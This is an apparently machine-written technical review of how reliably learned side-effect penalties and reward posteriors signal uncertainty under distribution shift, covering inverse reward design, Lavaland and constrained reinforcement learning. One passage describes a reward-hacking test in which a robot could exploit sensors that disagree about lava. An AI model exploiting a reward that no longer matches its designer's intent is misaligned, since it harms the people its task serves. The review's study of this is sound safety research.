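# Uncertainty estimates for learned side-effect penalties under distribution shift

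## Learned penalties and what it means to be uncertain about them

A side-effect penalty is a number, zero or larger, that counts against an agent's task reward when the agent causes an undesired change that the reward does not account for. In the usual example, a household robot rewarded only for crossing a room quickly knocks over a vase on the shortest path. Designers can write such penalties by hand or train a model to estimate them from human feedback. The model's estimate is a learned penalty, and it can be wrong about objects, states and environments that the training data did not cover. Several families of methods try to measure the uncertainty of this estimate, which should be higher where the penalty has little data behind it. How reliable these measures are on unfamiliar inputs is an open question, and much of the evidence comes from related problems (reward models, image classifiers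 and models of how an environment behaves).

Side effects like the broken vase also occur in practice. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) collects cases from machines in use. A robot vacuum cleaner in Florida ran over animal faeces and smeared them around the house as it went on cleaning. Another, in South Korea, caught the hair of a woman asleep on the floor. A self-driving car that minimises travel time has no reason to slow down for a puddle beside pedestrians. The paper also classifies side effects by severity, reversibility and several other properties. A marked wall can be repainted, but a broken vase cannot be restored, so a robot cannot safely learn about vases by trial and error.

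### The robot, the vase and the penalty

The standard model of such a task is the Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each action in each state, and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, so if the reward doesn't account for the vase, the agent has no incentive to avoid breaking it.

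An early proposal put a general measure of impact into the reward. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) scores how far the current state has moved from a baseline state, multiplies the score by a scaling parameter, and subtracts the result from the task reward. The designer has to set that parameter high enough that the penalty outweighs the small gain from walking into the vase instead of around it, but low enough that it doesn't outweigh the large gain from breaking eggs when the task requires it. A learned penalty uses information from people that this method lacks, such as the fact that they mind about vases in particular.

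Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, give a clear version of the learning step. A state in their vase domain consists of the robot's two coordinates, whether there is a vase at that spot, and whether the floor there has a carpet. Each move costs 1 and succeeds with probability 0.8. Breaking a vase is a mild side effect on a carpet and a severe one on a hard floor.

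The robot starts with no knowledge of side effects, and its default is that every action in every state is safe. It then asks a person about some states (which ones to ask about is a problem of its own). The person may approve or disapprove of an action, correct it, rank two actions, or demonstrate a safe one, and in the richer formats also states how bad the harm is. Each answer becomes a label on a state and an action: no harm, mild harm or severe harm. A random forest then extends the labels to states that nobody labelled. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each usually grown on a different random resample of the data. A tree sorts an input through a series of questions about its features until it arrives at a leaf, and predicts from the training examples in that leaf. The forest's label turns into a penalty of 0, 5 or 10, and the robot plans with the combination

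reward(s, a) = w₁ × task reward(s, a) − w₂ × penalty(s, a)

where s is the state, a the action, and both weights equal 1 in the experiments. (Anand and Saisubramanian actually work with costs and add the penalty to them, which comes to the same thing.)

If we ignore failed moves, these numbers mean the robot will accept up to nine extra moves to spare a vase on a hard floor, up to four for a vase on a carpet, and none for an object with a predicted penalty of 0. The learned penalty also changed behaviour in a street-navigation domain where some harm was unavoidable. The average cost of reaching the goal was about 36 for a robot that ignored side effects, about 49 for one with the learned penalty, and about 51 for one that knew the true penalties.

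Two details of this set-up produce confident errors. First, when a person expresses only disapproval, the label defaults to severe harm, so a vase on a carpet gets a penalty of 10 when the true value is 5, and more answers in the same format reinforce the mistake. Second, the forest trains only on the vase and carpet indicators. This is sensible because what the robot learns in one corner of the room then applies in every other, but it also means that the forest cannot distinguish a laptop on the floor from a bare patch of floor. It receives the same input for both and returns the same penalty, 0. A model that used camera images would at least receive an input it had not seen before, which leaves the question of how it would handle that input.

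### Why one number is not enough

Suppose the model returns a penalty of 0 both for floor that people have approved fifty times and for an object that nobody has ever labelled. The planner treats the two alike. Reporting a probability of harm instead of a label does not fully solve this, because a single probability doesn't show how much is known. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate this with a coin in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*. If you know that a coin is fair, the probability of heads is 1/2. If you know nothing about the coin and consider every bias equally likely, averaging over the biases also gives 1/2.

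They divide uncertainty into the usual two kinds, aleatoric and epistemic. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome or the label, and more data would not reduce it. The standard example is the toss of a fair coin. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Their example is the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". A reader who doesn't know Swahili might think the two meanings equally likely, as with the coin, but could find the answer in a dictionary. For the robot, the one-in-five chance that a move fails is aleatoric, and so is honest disagreement among labellers over whether a scuff on the floor counts as harm. Uncertainty about whether people mind a crushed laptop is epistemic, and asking the owner would resolve it.

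The source of an agent's uncertainty matters when the agent has options besides acting at once. If a robot can ask a question, wait or take a longer route, knowing the source helps it judge whether asking would be useful. An agent that must act at once can only weigh outcomes by their overall probability, so the source doesn't affect its choice. Hüllermeier and Waegeman report that Bayesians often make this argument.

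Most reinforcement-learning systems do not distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by default. Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning*, note that the deep Q-network, a widely used method that trains a neural network to predict the future reward of each action, outputs a single average value and no uncertainty. They argue that a better system should, among other properties, have higher epistemic uncertainty in environments very different from the training environments. The same requirement applies to side-effect penalties, but their experiments modelled only rewards and so do not show whether any method meets it for penalties.

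### Splitting the uncertainty

To get at the epistemic part, one needs more than one model. Fit several models that all agree reasonably well with the labels, ask each for its probability p that an action causes harm, and compare. The comparison uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. For a yes-or-no outcome,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

which is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1 and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5. The decomposition is then

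epistemic part = H(average of the models' p) − average of the models' H(p)

The first term on the right is the total uncertainty. The second is the aleatoric part, the uncertainty that would remain on average if we knew which model was right. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes the difference between the two as the reduction in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters. Strictly, the average should be over the posterior, the probability distribution over possible models given the data, but a handful of trained models is used to approximate it.

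Two models are enough to see how it behaves.

| Predicted probability of harm | Total (bits) | Aleatoric (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 1 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

When both models predict 0.5, the outcome is a toss-up under each, and more labels would not help. When one predicts 0.01 and the other 0.99, the average is still 0.5, but each prediction is nearly certain and the two conflict, so almost all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The decomposition is useful here because the average alone can't distinguish this lack of knowledge from a toss-up.

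When both models output 0.01, the formula gives almost no uncertainty of any kind. That is correct if the action is harmless. But the formula gives the same result if the action breaks something unlike anything in the training data and both models happen to extrapolate in the same direction. Agreement between the models is evidence about harm only if they would have disagreed had they been wrong, so the usefulness of the estimate depends on how often wrong models disagree.

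A random forest already contains models to compare, since each tree makes its own prediction. Shaker and Hüllermeier (2020), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests*, computed this decomposition from the individual trees. With two classes, a tree's probability of harm is the number of harmful examples in the leaf plus 1, divided by the total number of examples in the leaf plus 2. A leaf with 98 harmless examples and no harmful ones therefore gives a probability of 0.01. If a new object lands in a leaf like that in every tree, the forest predicts that it is harmless with almost no uncertainty, even if it has little in common with the examples in those leaves. Trees are prone to this because a leaf gives the same probability throughout its region, even far from the training data. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) contrasts this flat extrapolation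 with a modified tree whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples.

The same leaf formula also produces the opposite mistake. If two trees have leaves that each hold one harmless example, both return a 1/3 probability of harm. The decomposition then reports 0.92 bits of uncertainty, all of it aleatoric, although a few more labels would shrink it. Shaker and Hüllermeier also describe an alternative that measures how well the data in a leaf support each possible probability of harm. For the leaf with one example, it gives an epistemic score of 1/3 and an aleatoric score of 0. They tested both measures on tabular data sets, including one on diabetes, by letting the classifier abstain where it was least certain. Anand and Saisubramanian use the same kind of model for their penalty but report average penalties and task costs, not the spread of the trees' predictions. The calculation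 carries over directly to their model, but neither paper tests how reliable it is for a side-effect penalty.

### How much weight the split can bear

The line between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the designer's choices. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the decomposition a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. In the vase domain, for example, removing the carpet indicator means that identical-looking broken vases get the label "mild" one day and "severe" the next, which the model can only treat as noise. Restoring the indicator removes the noise, because the floor determined the severity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman argue that a richer description tends to turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, since a model with more features needs more data to fit. They also note that the calculation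 normally assumes that the true answer is among the models under consideration, and doesn't measure the risk that it isn't.

Measured uncertainty also depends on what counts as "a model". *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes an experiment on a toy regression problem with groups of ten random forests, with 1 to 64 trees per forest. The measured epistemic uncertainty fell as the forests grew, most visibly in the gaps between training points, even though those gaps held no more data than before. Each forest averages its trees, and large averages resemble one another, so the disagreement was among the trees within each forest, where a comparison between forests misses it.

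The formula itself is also disputed. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists known defects of the epistemic term: it is not largest under complete ignorance, and it changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. For example, models that predict 0.3 and 0.7 give 0.12 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while models that predict 0.01 and 0.41 give 0.21, although the gap is 0.4 in both cases. The paper instead uses the variance of the predictions, which is 0.04 in both cases. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) argues that such differences are not defects but consequences of the function chosen to score predictions. For a learned penalty, the choice of formula would affect the size of a warning far more than whether one appears. If both models predict 0.01, the epistemic term and the variance are both zero, as is every other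 measure that compares the models' predictions.

### What can change between training and use

New objects and new terrain are the simplest kind of distribution shift. For example, the robot and the room are the same, but there is now a laptop on the floor. The uncertainty estimate will reflect this change only if the penalty models' features can express it and the models extrapolate differently from one another.

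*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) divides one step of interaction into five parts that can change: the state in which an episode starts, the way sensors turn a state into an observation, the way software and hardware carry out the policy, the way the environment responds to an action, and the way it assigns reward. Several of these can change at once if the robot moves to another house. A waxed floor may make more of its moves fail, a different camera may alter what a vase looks like, and the new owners may treasure a rug that the old owners walked on in boots. The rug is the hardest case because the correct penalty has changed while the input can look entirely familiar, so examining the input won't reveal the change. Saisubramanian and colleagues note that the vacuum cleaner's trouble with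 hair came to light only after the product had gone on sale in Asia.

The robot's own planning can also cause a shift. When Anand and Saisubramanian's robot collects corrections, a person watches it follow its original policy in selected states and steps in where necessary, so the feedback concerns that policy's choices. Once the robot has a penalty model, it plans again, and the new policy favours states where the predicted penalty is low. Some of those states are safe, but in others the model underestimates the harm, and the predicted penalty alone does not distinguish the two. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a distribution shift, since they reserve the term for a change in the mechanism that generates the data, and a policy update changes only which states the agent visits. Their definition is reasonable for specifying precisely what a robot is robust to. For a penalty model,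 a wider definition that covers any difference between the inputs in training and in use is more useful, because the inputs differ from the training data whichever definition is used.

Hüllermeier and Waegeman write that if one cannot rule out a sudden change in the distribution, both prediction and uncertainty assessment become difficult, "if not impossible".

### How to tell whether an uncertainty estimate is any good

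Every test of an uncertainty estimate is indirect, because data sets record what happened and not how uncertain a model should have been. The common tests measure different properties, so an estimate can pass one and fail another.

A model is well calibrated when its stated uncertainty matches its actual error. For example, about one in ten of the actions it gives a 10% chance of harm should cause harm. The usual summary, expected calibration error, groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. Gillis and Trappenberg warn that the result is sensitive to the grouping. Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If 5% of actions in a house do damage, a model that assigns every action a 5% chance of damage is perfectly calibrated but cannot help the robot choose a path.

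When the model predicts a number, such as the size of a penalty, the corresponding test is interval coverage, the share of cases in which the interval contains the true value. 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. Hüllermeier and Waegeman distinguish marginal coverage, which holds on average over all inputs, from conditional coverage, which holds for (almost) every input. If 90% of cases involve bare floor and 10% involve laptops, intervals that always contain the true penalty for bare floor and never for laptops still have 90% marginal coverage.

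Rank correlation with error measures whether inputs with higher uncertainty also have larger errors. It runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relation. Because it depends only on the order of the values, not their size, an uncertainty estimate that is ten times too small everywhere can still score a perfect 1. That is fine for a robot that only has to choose which of two objects to ask about, but dangerous for one that uses the uncertainty to set the size of a safety margin.

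Researchers usually measure how well uncertainty detects unfamiliar inputs with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The AUROC measures detection of novelty and does not directly measure detection of harm. A doormat in a new colour and a laptop on the floor are both unfamiliar, and flagging either counts equally toward the score.

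## Inferring a distribution over rewards from the designer's reward

A handful of trained models only approximates the posterior. If the candidate reward functions are simple enough, one can estimate the posterior itself, using the reward function the designer wrote as evidence instead of labels on actions. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, develop this approach with the example of an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target. She expects grass and dirt, so she writes a reward for arriving quickly and staying off the grass. When deployed, the robot encounters lava, which her reward has no term for. A robot that optimizes the reward as written will drive through the lava if that is the shortest way.

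Alice's reward worked on the maps she had in mind. Those maps had no lava, so a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour, and her writing one rather than the other is no evidence of which she wanted. Inverse reward design therefore treats the written reward (the "proxy") as an observation about the intended reward, interpreted in the context of the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people understand speech. On hearing that some of the apples are red, most people infer that not all of them are, since a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. By the same logic, leaving out a lava penalty would suggest that lava is fine only if the training maps contained lava.

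The method models a whole reward function rather than a separate side-effect penalty. The difference is small here, because Alice's reward lacks only a penalty on lava, and the paper describes the drive through the lava as a negative side effect.

### From the written reward to a posterior

The reward for a trajectory ξ (the sequence of states in one run) is a weighted sum of features, w · φ(ξ). In the simplest case, each feature is the number of steps the robot takes on one type of terrain, and its weight is the reward per step on that terrain.

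The calculation starts with the behaviour that the written weights produce in training. The designer expects the robot to be roughly optimal, choosing each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its written reward. Averaging the trajectories' features under these probabilities gives a vector φ̃, for example eleven steps on dirt, one on grass and one on the target.

Next comes the likelihood, the probability that a designer whose intended weights are w* would write the weights w̃:

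P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w* · φ̃)

Here w* · φ̃ is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward leads to in training, and β measures how reliably the designer writes a reward that leads to the best behaviour. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random.

Bayes' rule then turns this around. The posterior probability that some candidate w is the intended reward is

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

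where P(w) is the prior, the probability of w before seeing what Alice wrote, and Z(w) adds up exp(β w · φ) over all the rewards she could have written, each with its own average features φ.

As a toy example of the formula, suppose the training map allows only two behaviours, taking a path over dirt or a shortcut over grass. Alice could have written either of two rewards, one leading to each behaviour, and she wrote the one that leads to the dirt path. There are four candidates for the reward she intended, all equally likely beforehand, and β is 1.

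| Candidate for the intended reward | Value of dirt path | Value of grass shortcut | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirt better, lava 0 | −1 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.297 |
| Dirt better, lava −100 | −1 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.297 |
| Dirt better, lava +100 | −1 | −2 | 0.731 | 0.297 |
| Grass better, lava 0 | −2 | −1 | 0.269 | 0.109 |

The reward Alice wrote is evidence against the candidate that prefers grass, but it doesn't distinguish between the other three, which differ on lava. Trusting Alice more doesn't change this. At β = 5, the grass candidate's probability falls to 0.2% and the other three have about a third each. A posterior should behave this way, narrowing where training provided evidence and staying as wide as the prior elsewhere.

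In this example, the average reward for lava is 0, the same as in Alice's literal reward, so a robot that plans with the average will drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw samples from the posterior and plan for the worst of them.

A penalty cannot be negative, so using a side-effect penalty rules out the candidate in which lava is worth +100. The average penalty for a lava cell then becomes about 42, enough to make even a planner that considers only the average avoid lava. But that number comes entirely from the prior. If the candidates had put lava at 0 or −1, the robot would be far less cautious on the same evidence. In the published NIPS reviews of *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), one reviewer asked what to do about the prior. The published version requires the prior to give weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward, but doesn't explain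 how to choose such a prior.

### The normalising constant

Without Z(w), the posterior would favour candidates that assign high rewards to everything. Adding 10 to the value of both paths in the toy case multiplies the numerator by about 22,000, but it multiplies Z(w) by the same factor, so the two cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, in general, shifting all the features by a constant leaves the posterior unchanged.

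Z(w) is hard to compute. Each of its terms requires solving a planning problem to find what the robot would do under some other written reward, and if the weights can take any value, there are infinitely many such rewards. The paper presents two approximations.

One way to approximate Z(w) is to draw a finite set of weight vectors, find the behaviour that each produces in the training environment, and sum over those behaviours. Inverse Reward Design reports that it helped to include the behaviour that is optimal for the candidate w itself. A candidate whose best behaviour is missing from the sum gets too small a Z(w), and so too high a posterior probability.

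The other approximation replaces the rewards that Alice could have written with the trajectories that the robot could have taken:

Z(w) ≈ (sum over all trajectories of exp(w · φ(ξ)))^β

This is the constant used in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard method for inferring a reward from demonstrations. In effect, the robot solves the training environment with the written reward, treats the resulting behaviour as if a person had demonstrated it β times, and infers a reward from those demonstrations. A larger β represents more trust in the designer.

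The method can also use several training environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the method multiplies the likelihoods of these rewards, assuming her choices are independent given the true reward. If one of the environments contained lava, it could provide the missing evidence. In that paper, the robot plans with the posterior mean, so the remaining uncertainty does not affect its behavior.

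### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested inverse reward design in a gridworld called Lavaland, which has four types of terrain: target, dirt, grass and lava. Apart from the target, the training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map was 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They measured the share of runs in which the robot touched lava and compared it with that of a robot that optimised the written reward literally.

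The experiment had four conditions. In the easiest, the robot had an indicator for each terrain, including one for lava that was always off in training. A second condition tested reward hacking, where a robot exploits a reward that no longer matches what the designer wanted. The robot had two terrain sensors that always agreed in training, but on the test map one reported lava as grass and the other reported it as the target. In both conditions the experimenters drew the written reward at random.

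The other two conditions hid each cell's terrain and replaced the indicators with 50 numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution whose mean and variance depended on the terrain. The designer intended +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and forgot that lava might exist. In the "raw observations" condition, the written reward was a linear regression from the 50 numbers to those values, fitted on 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. In the "classifier features" condition, a classifier sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, and the written reward gave each class its intended value.

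With indicator features, the robots that used the posterior mostly avoided the lava and were misled less often by the disagreeing sensors. The results were similar with raw observations, which is more impressive because none of the 50 numbers was labelled as lava. Every method, including the literal baseline, did much worse with classifier features.

The classifier has no class for lava, so it labels each lava cell as one of the terrains it knows. A single lava cell mislabeled as the target is enough to attract the literal robot. If a map has five lava cells and each has an independent 10% chance of being labeled as the target, the chance that at least one is mislabeled this way is 41%.

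The posterior is also worse for another reason. Inference looks for a linear reward on the raw observations that would explain the robot's training behaviour. When the written reward is linear in those observations, an exact match exists, and inference only has to find which other rewards would explain the behaviour equally well. When the robot plans on a classifier's labels instead, its behaviour depends on a non-linear function of the observations. Inference then has to find a linear reward that fits this behaviour tolerably and also work out how uncertain to be about it. The paper attributes the poorer results to having to do both. A penalty model that takes a perception system's output as its input has the same problem.

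These results support the idea but don't measure the effect precisely. The chart in *Inverse Reward Design* has no printed values, though its axis runs to 0.4 for the two easy conditions and to 0.8 for the two hard ones, and a NIPS reviewer of the submitted draft asked what the error bars meant. The authors also chose their planner by comparing several on the two easy conditions. No person wrote any of the rewards, and another reviewer asked for a real-world task with a human-provided reward. Whether the agent touches lava depends on both the posterior and the cautious planner, so the results don't test the posterior alone. The paper doesn't report whether the posterior's variance was higher where the reward was more wrong, so Lavaland doesn't show that the variance ranks errors well or has the right scale.

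### Lava with and without a feature of its own

A simpler learner helps explain why the posterior coped with lava that had no indicator. Suppose the reward is linear in the features, and the learner receives a numerical reward label for each training cell, with noise of variance 1. Each weight has an independent normal prior with mean 0 and variance 1. After n labelled cells of one terrain, the posterior variance of that terrain's weight is 1/(1 + n), so 99 labels for dirt and 99 for grass reduce each variance to 0.01. When the weights are independent, the variance of a new cell's reward is the sum, over features, of the feature's value squared times the variance of its weight.

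| What the sensors report for the new cell | Variance of its reward |
|---|---|
| Dirt = 1 | 0.01 |
| Lava = 1, a feature never active in training | 1 |
| Dirt = 0.5, grass = 0.5 | 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.01 = 0.005 |
| Dirt = 0.5, grass = 0.5, heat = 0.1, with heat never active in training | 0.005 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.015 |

If lava has its own feature, the learner has no data on that feature's weight, so the weight's variance stays at its prior value of 1 and the warning is a hundred times stronger than for dirt.

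If the sensors encode lava as half dirt and half grass, the variance is 0.005. The learner is therefore more confident about lava, for which it has no labels, than about dirt, for which it has 99. Averaging two independently estimated weights cancels some of their errors, which would justify the confidence if the new cell were a mixture of dirt and grass. If the posterior means equal Lavaland's values, the predicted reward for lava is −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.07. If the true reward is −10, the prediction is wrong by about 140 standard deviations. More data of the same kind makes the overconfidence worse, since with 999 labels for each terrain the variance for lava falls to 0.0005.

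The variance depends heavily on how the sensor signal is encoded. The heat sensor responds only weakly to lava, so the variance for lava is barely above that for dirt. With the same prior on the signal's weight, recording it in units ten times smaller, so that it reads 1 instead of 0.1, raises the variance to 1.005, although the robot's information about lava has not changed.

A posterior handles the two disagreeing sensors in Lavaland well. Suppose both sensors read 1 on 99 labelled target cells. The labels fix the sum of the two weights but not how the reward divides between them. The posterior variance of the reward is then about 0.01 for a new cell on which both sensors read 1, and about 0.5 for a cell on which only one does. The variance is higher in the second case because the features can represent the unfamiliar combination, even though each sensor's reading is familiar.

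This probably also explains the success with raw observations. Three known terrains leave much of a 50-dimensional space unexplored, and lava that differs from them in an unexplored direction gets a high variance. Lava whose average features were midway between those of dirt and grass would be a much harder test, but the paper does not report one.

A posterior over reward weights measures uncertainty only about the features it includes. If those features are just indicators for vases and carpet, even an exact Bayesian calculation would be as confident about a laptop as about bare floor, because both have the same feature values.

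### Rewards outside the hypothesis space

The model needs both good features and the ability to combine them in the right way. The hypothesis space is the set of reward functions to which the prior gives any weight, and a reward outside it has zero posterior probability whatever the data. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name their restriction to linear rewards as a key limitation. In their example, each terrain in Lavaland is encoded by its red, green and blue colour values. This makes lava clearly distinguishable from everything else, but a linear reward probably cannot represent what Alice wants.

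Some made-up colour values show why. Suppose lava is pure red, grass is pure green, and brown dirt is a mixture of 0.6 red and 0.3 green. A linear reward that gives grass −0.2 and dirt +0.1 must then give red a weight of about +0.27, which makes lava more attractive than dirt. The learner cannot keep those two values and also consider that lava might be a disaster, because a red weight of −10 would lower dirt's reward to about −6. Plenty of labels for dirt and grass would therefore produce a narrow posterior around a wrong answer, and its variance would not reflect the possibility that lava is a disaster.

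Hadfield-Menell's (2021) thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, has a related result for a robot that takes orders from a person and may deviate from them to serve the person better. If the robot's model of the person's preferences omits something the person cares about, the robot will keep choosing suboptimal actions with positive probability, no matter how many orders it receives. The lava example uses a written reward instead of orders, but the robot's model has the same kind of omission.

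A richer model could fix this. In the colour example, a term for "red without green" would let lava and dirt have unrelated rewards. But training may not determine the weight on each added term, so the posterior widens for harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. A robot that avoids whatever it is unsure about then becomes less useful and, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

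Even without extra terms, the posterior from a single written reward can be too wide. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a flight-booking assistant. Alice, its designer, would pay $5 to avoid a layover and $3 to avoid a red-eye (a flight with an overnight leg). She adjusts the reward until the assistant picks the right flight, a $7 nonstop. She never notices that she forgot to penalise red-eyes, because the assistant never wrongly picked one. Inverse reward design infers that the nonstop was the best flight available, but remains uncertain about her view of red-eyes. In the paper's simulated tests, the posterior from ordinary inverse reward design remained too uncertain to generalise well. Having the agent ask the designer to compare rewards narrowed it.

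The example is useful for learned penalties because it shows that a feature's weight can remain undetermined even when the feature is present in training, since the evidence concerns only the behaviour that the designer ended up with. In Lavaland, the unknown weight belonged to something absent from training.

### When the designer errs in other ways

The likelihood is also a simple model of a person. It assumes that Alice's mistakes are random and that she makes serious ones less often. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues list this as another limitation and suggest modeling systematic biases and studying real designers. A systematic bias could arise if Alice never thinks about rugs. She would then leave them out of the reward for every house, including those full of rugs, and each omission would count as evidence that walking on rugs in muddy boots is fine. The divide-and-conquer method multiplies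 likelihoods across environments, so it would count the same oversight several times, and the posterior would become more confident in this wrong conclusion with each house.

*Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) considers a different pattern of error, in which each feature's weight may be corrupted, independently across the written rewards. To be robust to this, the posterior should keep some probability on rewards that take one weight from one source and another weight from the other. The drawback is again a wider posterior.

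*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proved that when rewards are inferred from demonstrations, arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of the human can cause large errors in the inferred reward. Under further assumptions, the reward error grows at most in proportion to the model error. The paper warns that someone who relies on this bound when its conditions fail could get catastrophically bad inferences without knowing it. These results do not directly cover rewards written by a designer, but inverse reward design also infers the reward by inverting a model of human choice, and its posterior does not account for the chance that this model is wrong.

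### A later test in simulated navigation

In *Risk Averse Bayesian Reward Learning for Autonomous Navigation from Human Demonstration*, Ellis, Wigness and colleagues (2021) applied the idea in a more realistic setting, a simulated Clearpath Warthog (a wheeled ground robot) in a 3-D village with grass, asphalt and mud. Their method learns from demonstrations instead of a written reward. A person drove the robot in an area without mud, keeping almost entirely to the asphalt to show a preference for roads over grass. The learner then computed a posterior over 64 linear reward functions, in which each of the three terrains has a weight of −2, −1, 0 or 1.

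The method turns the posterior into a single reward function by computing the entropy of each weight's distribution separately, scaled so that 1 means complete uncertainty. If the entropy is at or above a threshold, set to 0.99 in the experiment, the terrain gets the lowest possible weight. Otherwise it gets the average of that distribution. Ellis and colleagues tried two priors, a nearly uniform one and an informed one (a Dirichlet distribution) that encodes preferences among terrains. The baseline was ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which leaves the weight of an unseen terrain at its initial value of 0. Each robot drove each of three test scenarios five times.

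| Method | Weight on mud | Time in mud, scenario 1 | Scenario 2 | Scenario 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior, uniform prior | −0.687 | 20.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Posterior, informed prior | −1.253 | 6.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Maximum-entropy baseline | 0 | 31.2% | 17.2% | 89.9% |

With either prior, the robot avoided mud completely in two of the three scenarios and spent less time in it than the baseline in the third. In scenario 2 the detour made the route more than 60% longer, but in scenario 3 the robot with the uniform prior took a slightly shorter route than the baseline.

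The result is good for the robot but is weaker evidence about uncertainty estimates. The entropy of the mud weight was 0.981 with the uniform prior and 0.797 with the informed one. Both are below the threshold, so the rule for uncertain terrain never applied to mud, and the robot used average weights throughout. The low weight on mud, which Ellis and colleagues attribute to its high uncertainty, is due in large part to the choice of allowed values. These were −2, −1, 0 and 1, which average −0.5, so a terrain the learner knows nothing about starts with a negative weight, whereas in the baseline it starts at 0. If the allowed values had run from −1 to 2, an unknown terrain would have started at +0.5.

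The entropies also barely distinguished terrain the robot had never encountered from terrain it had encountered and avoided. With the uniform prior, the entropy was 0.974 for grass, which the person had deliberately driven around, and 0.981 for mud, which the robot had never encountered. Ellis and colleagues note that lowering the threshold to 0.95 would have given both terrains the minimum weight of −2.

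The set-up was also favourable because the robot had a feature for mud before it had ever seen any, and the simulator supplied the true terrain label for every camera pixel. This matches the easiest condition in Lavaland, where the features already included an unused indicator for lava. Ellis and colleagues leave learning from raw sensor data to future work.

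## Distributions over costs and constraints learned from demonstrations and preferences

Ellis and colleagues' robot inferred a complete reward from a person's driving. Avoiding side effects requires less, because the designer has usually written the task reward already and the demonstrations only need to supply what it leaves out. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning uses the task reward and expert demonstrations to infer which states and actions the expert treats as off limits.

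Inverse constrained reinforcement learning produces a cost function, which scores how bad a state or action is, and a constraint, which caps the total cost. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that one can solve a constrained problem by multiplying the cost by a suitable number and subtracting the result from the reward. With a learned cost, the amount subtracted is a penalty in the sense used here, so uncertainty about the cost carries over to the penalty.

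### What an avoided shortcut reveals

Liu and colleagues explain the inference with a grid. The agent first plans without constraints and gets the straight path to the goal. The expert took a longer way, so the agent forbids a region on its own path that the expert never entered. It then replans and repeats the comparison until its path matches the expert's.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) puts this in terms of probability. If C is a set of constraints, the expert follows trajectory τ with probability

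P(τ | C) = exp(β × reward of τ) / Z(C)

if τ breaks none of the constraints in C, and with probability 0 otherwise. Z(C) adds up the same exponential over all allowed trajectories, and β measures how reliably the expert picks the best one. Forbidding a shortcut removes a large term from Z(C), which makes the expert's longer path more probable.

As an example of the formula, suppose a person walks from the living room to the kitchen and each move costs 1. Crossing the rug takes 4 moves, going around it takes 6, and going through the study takes 10. The person goes around the rug every time. There are four candidate sets of constraints, all equally likely beforehand, and β is 1.

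| Forbidden | Probability of one walk around the rug | Posterior after three walks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.119 | 0.1% |
| Study | 0.119 | 0.1% |
| Rug | 0.982 | 48.6% |
| Rug and study | 1 | 51.3% |

The probability that the rug is off limits is now 99.8%. The probability for the study is 51%, almost where it started, because a person with this task has little reason to go through the study even if it is allowed. The posterior correctly reflects that the demonstrations give the robot no guidance if a later task sends it there.

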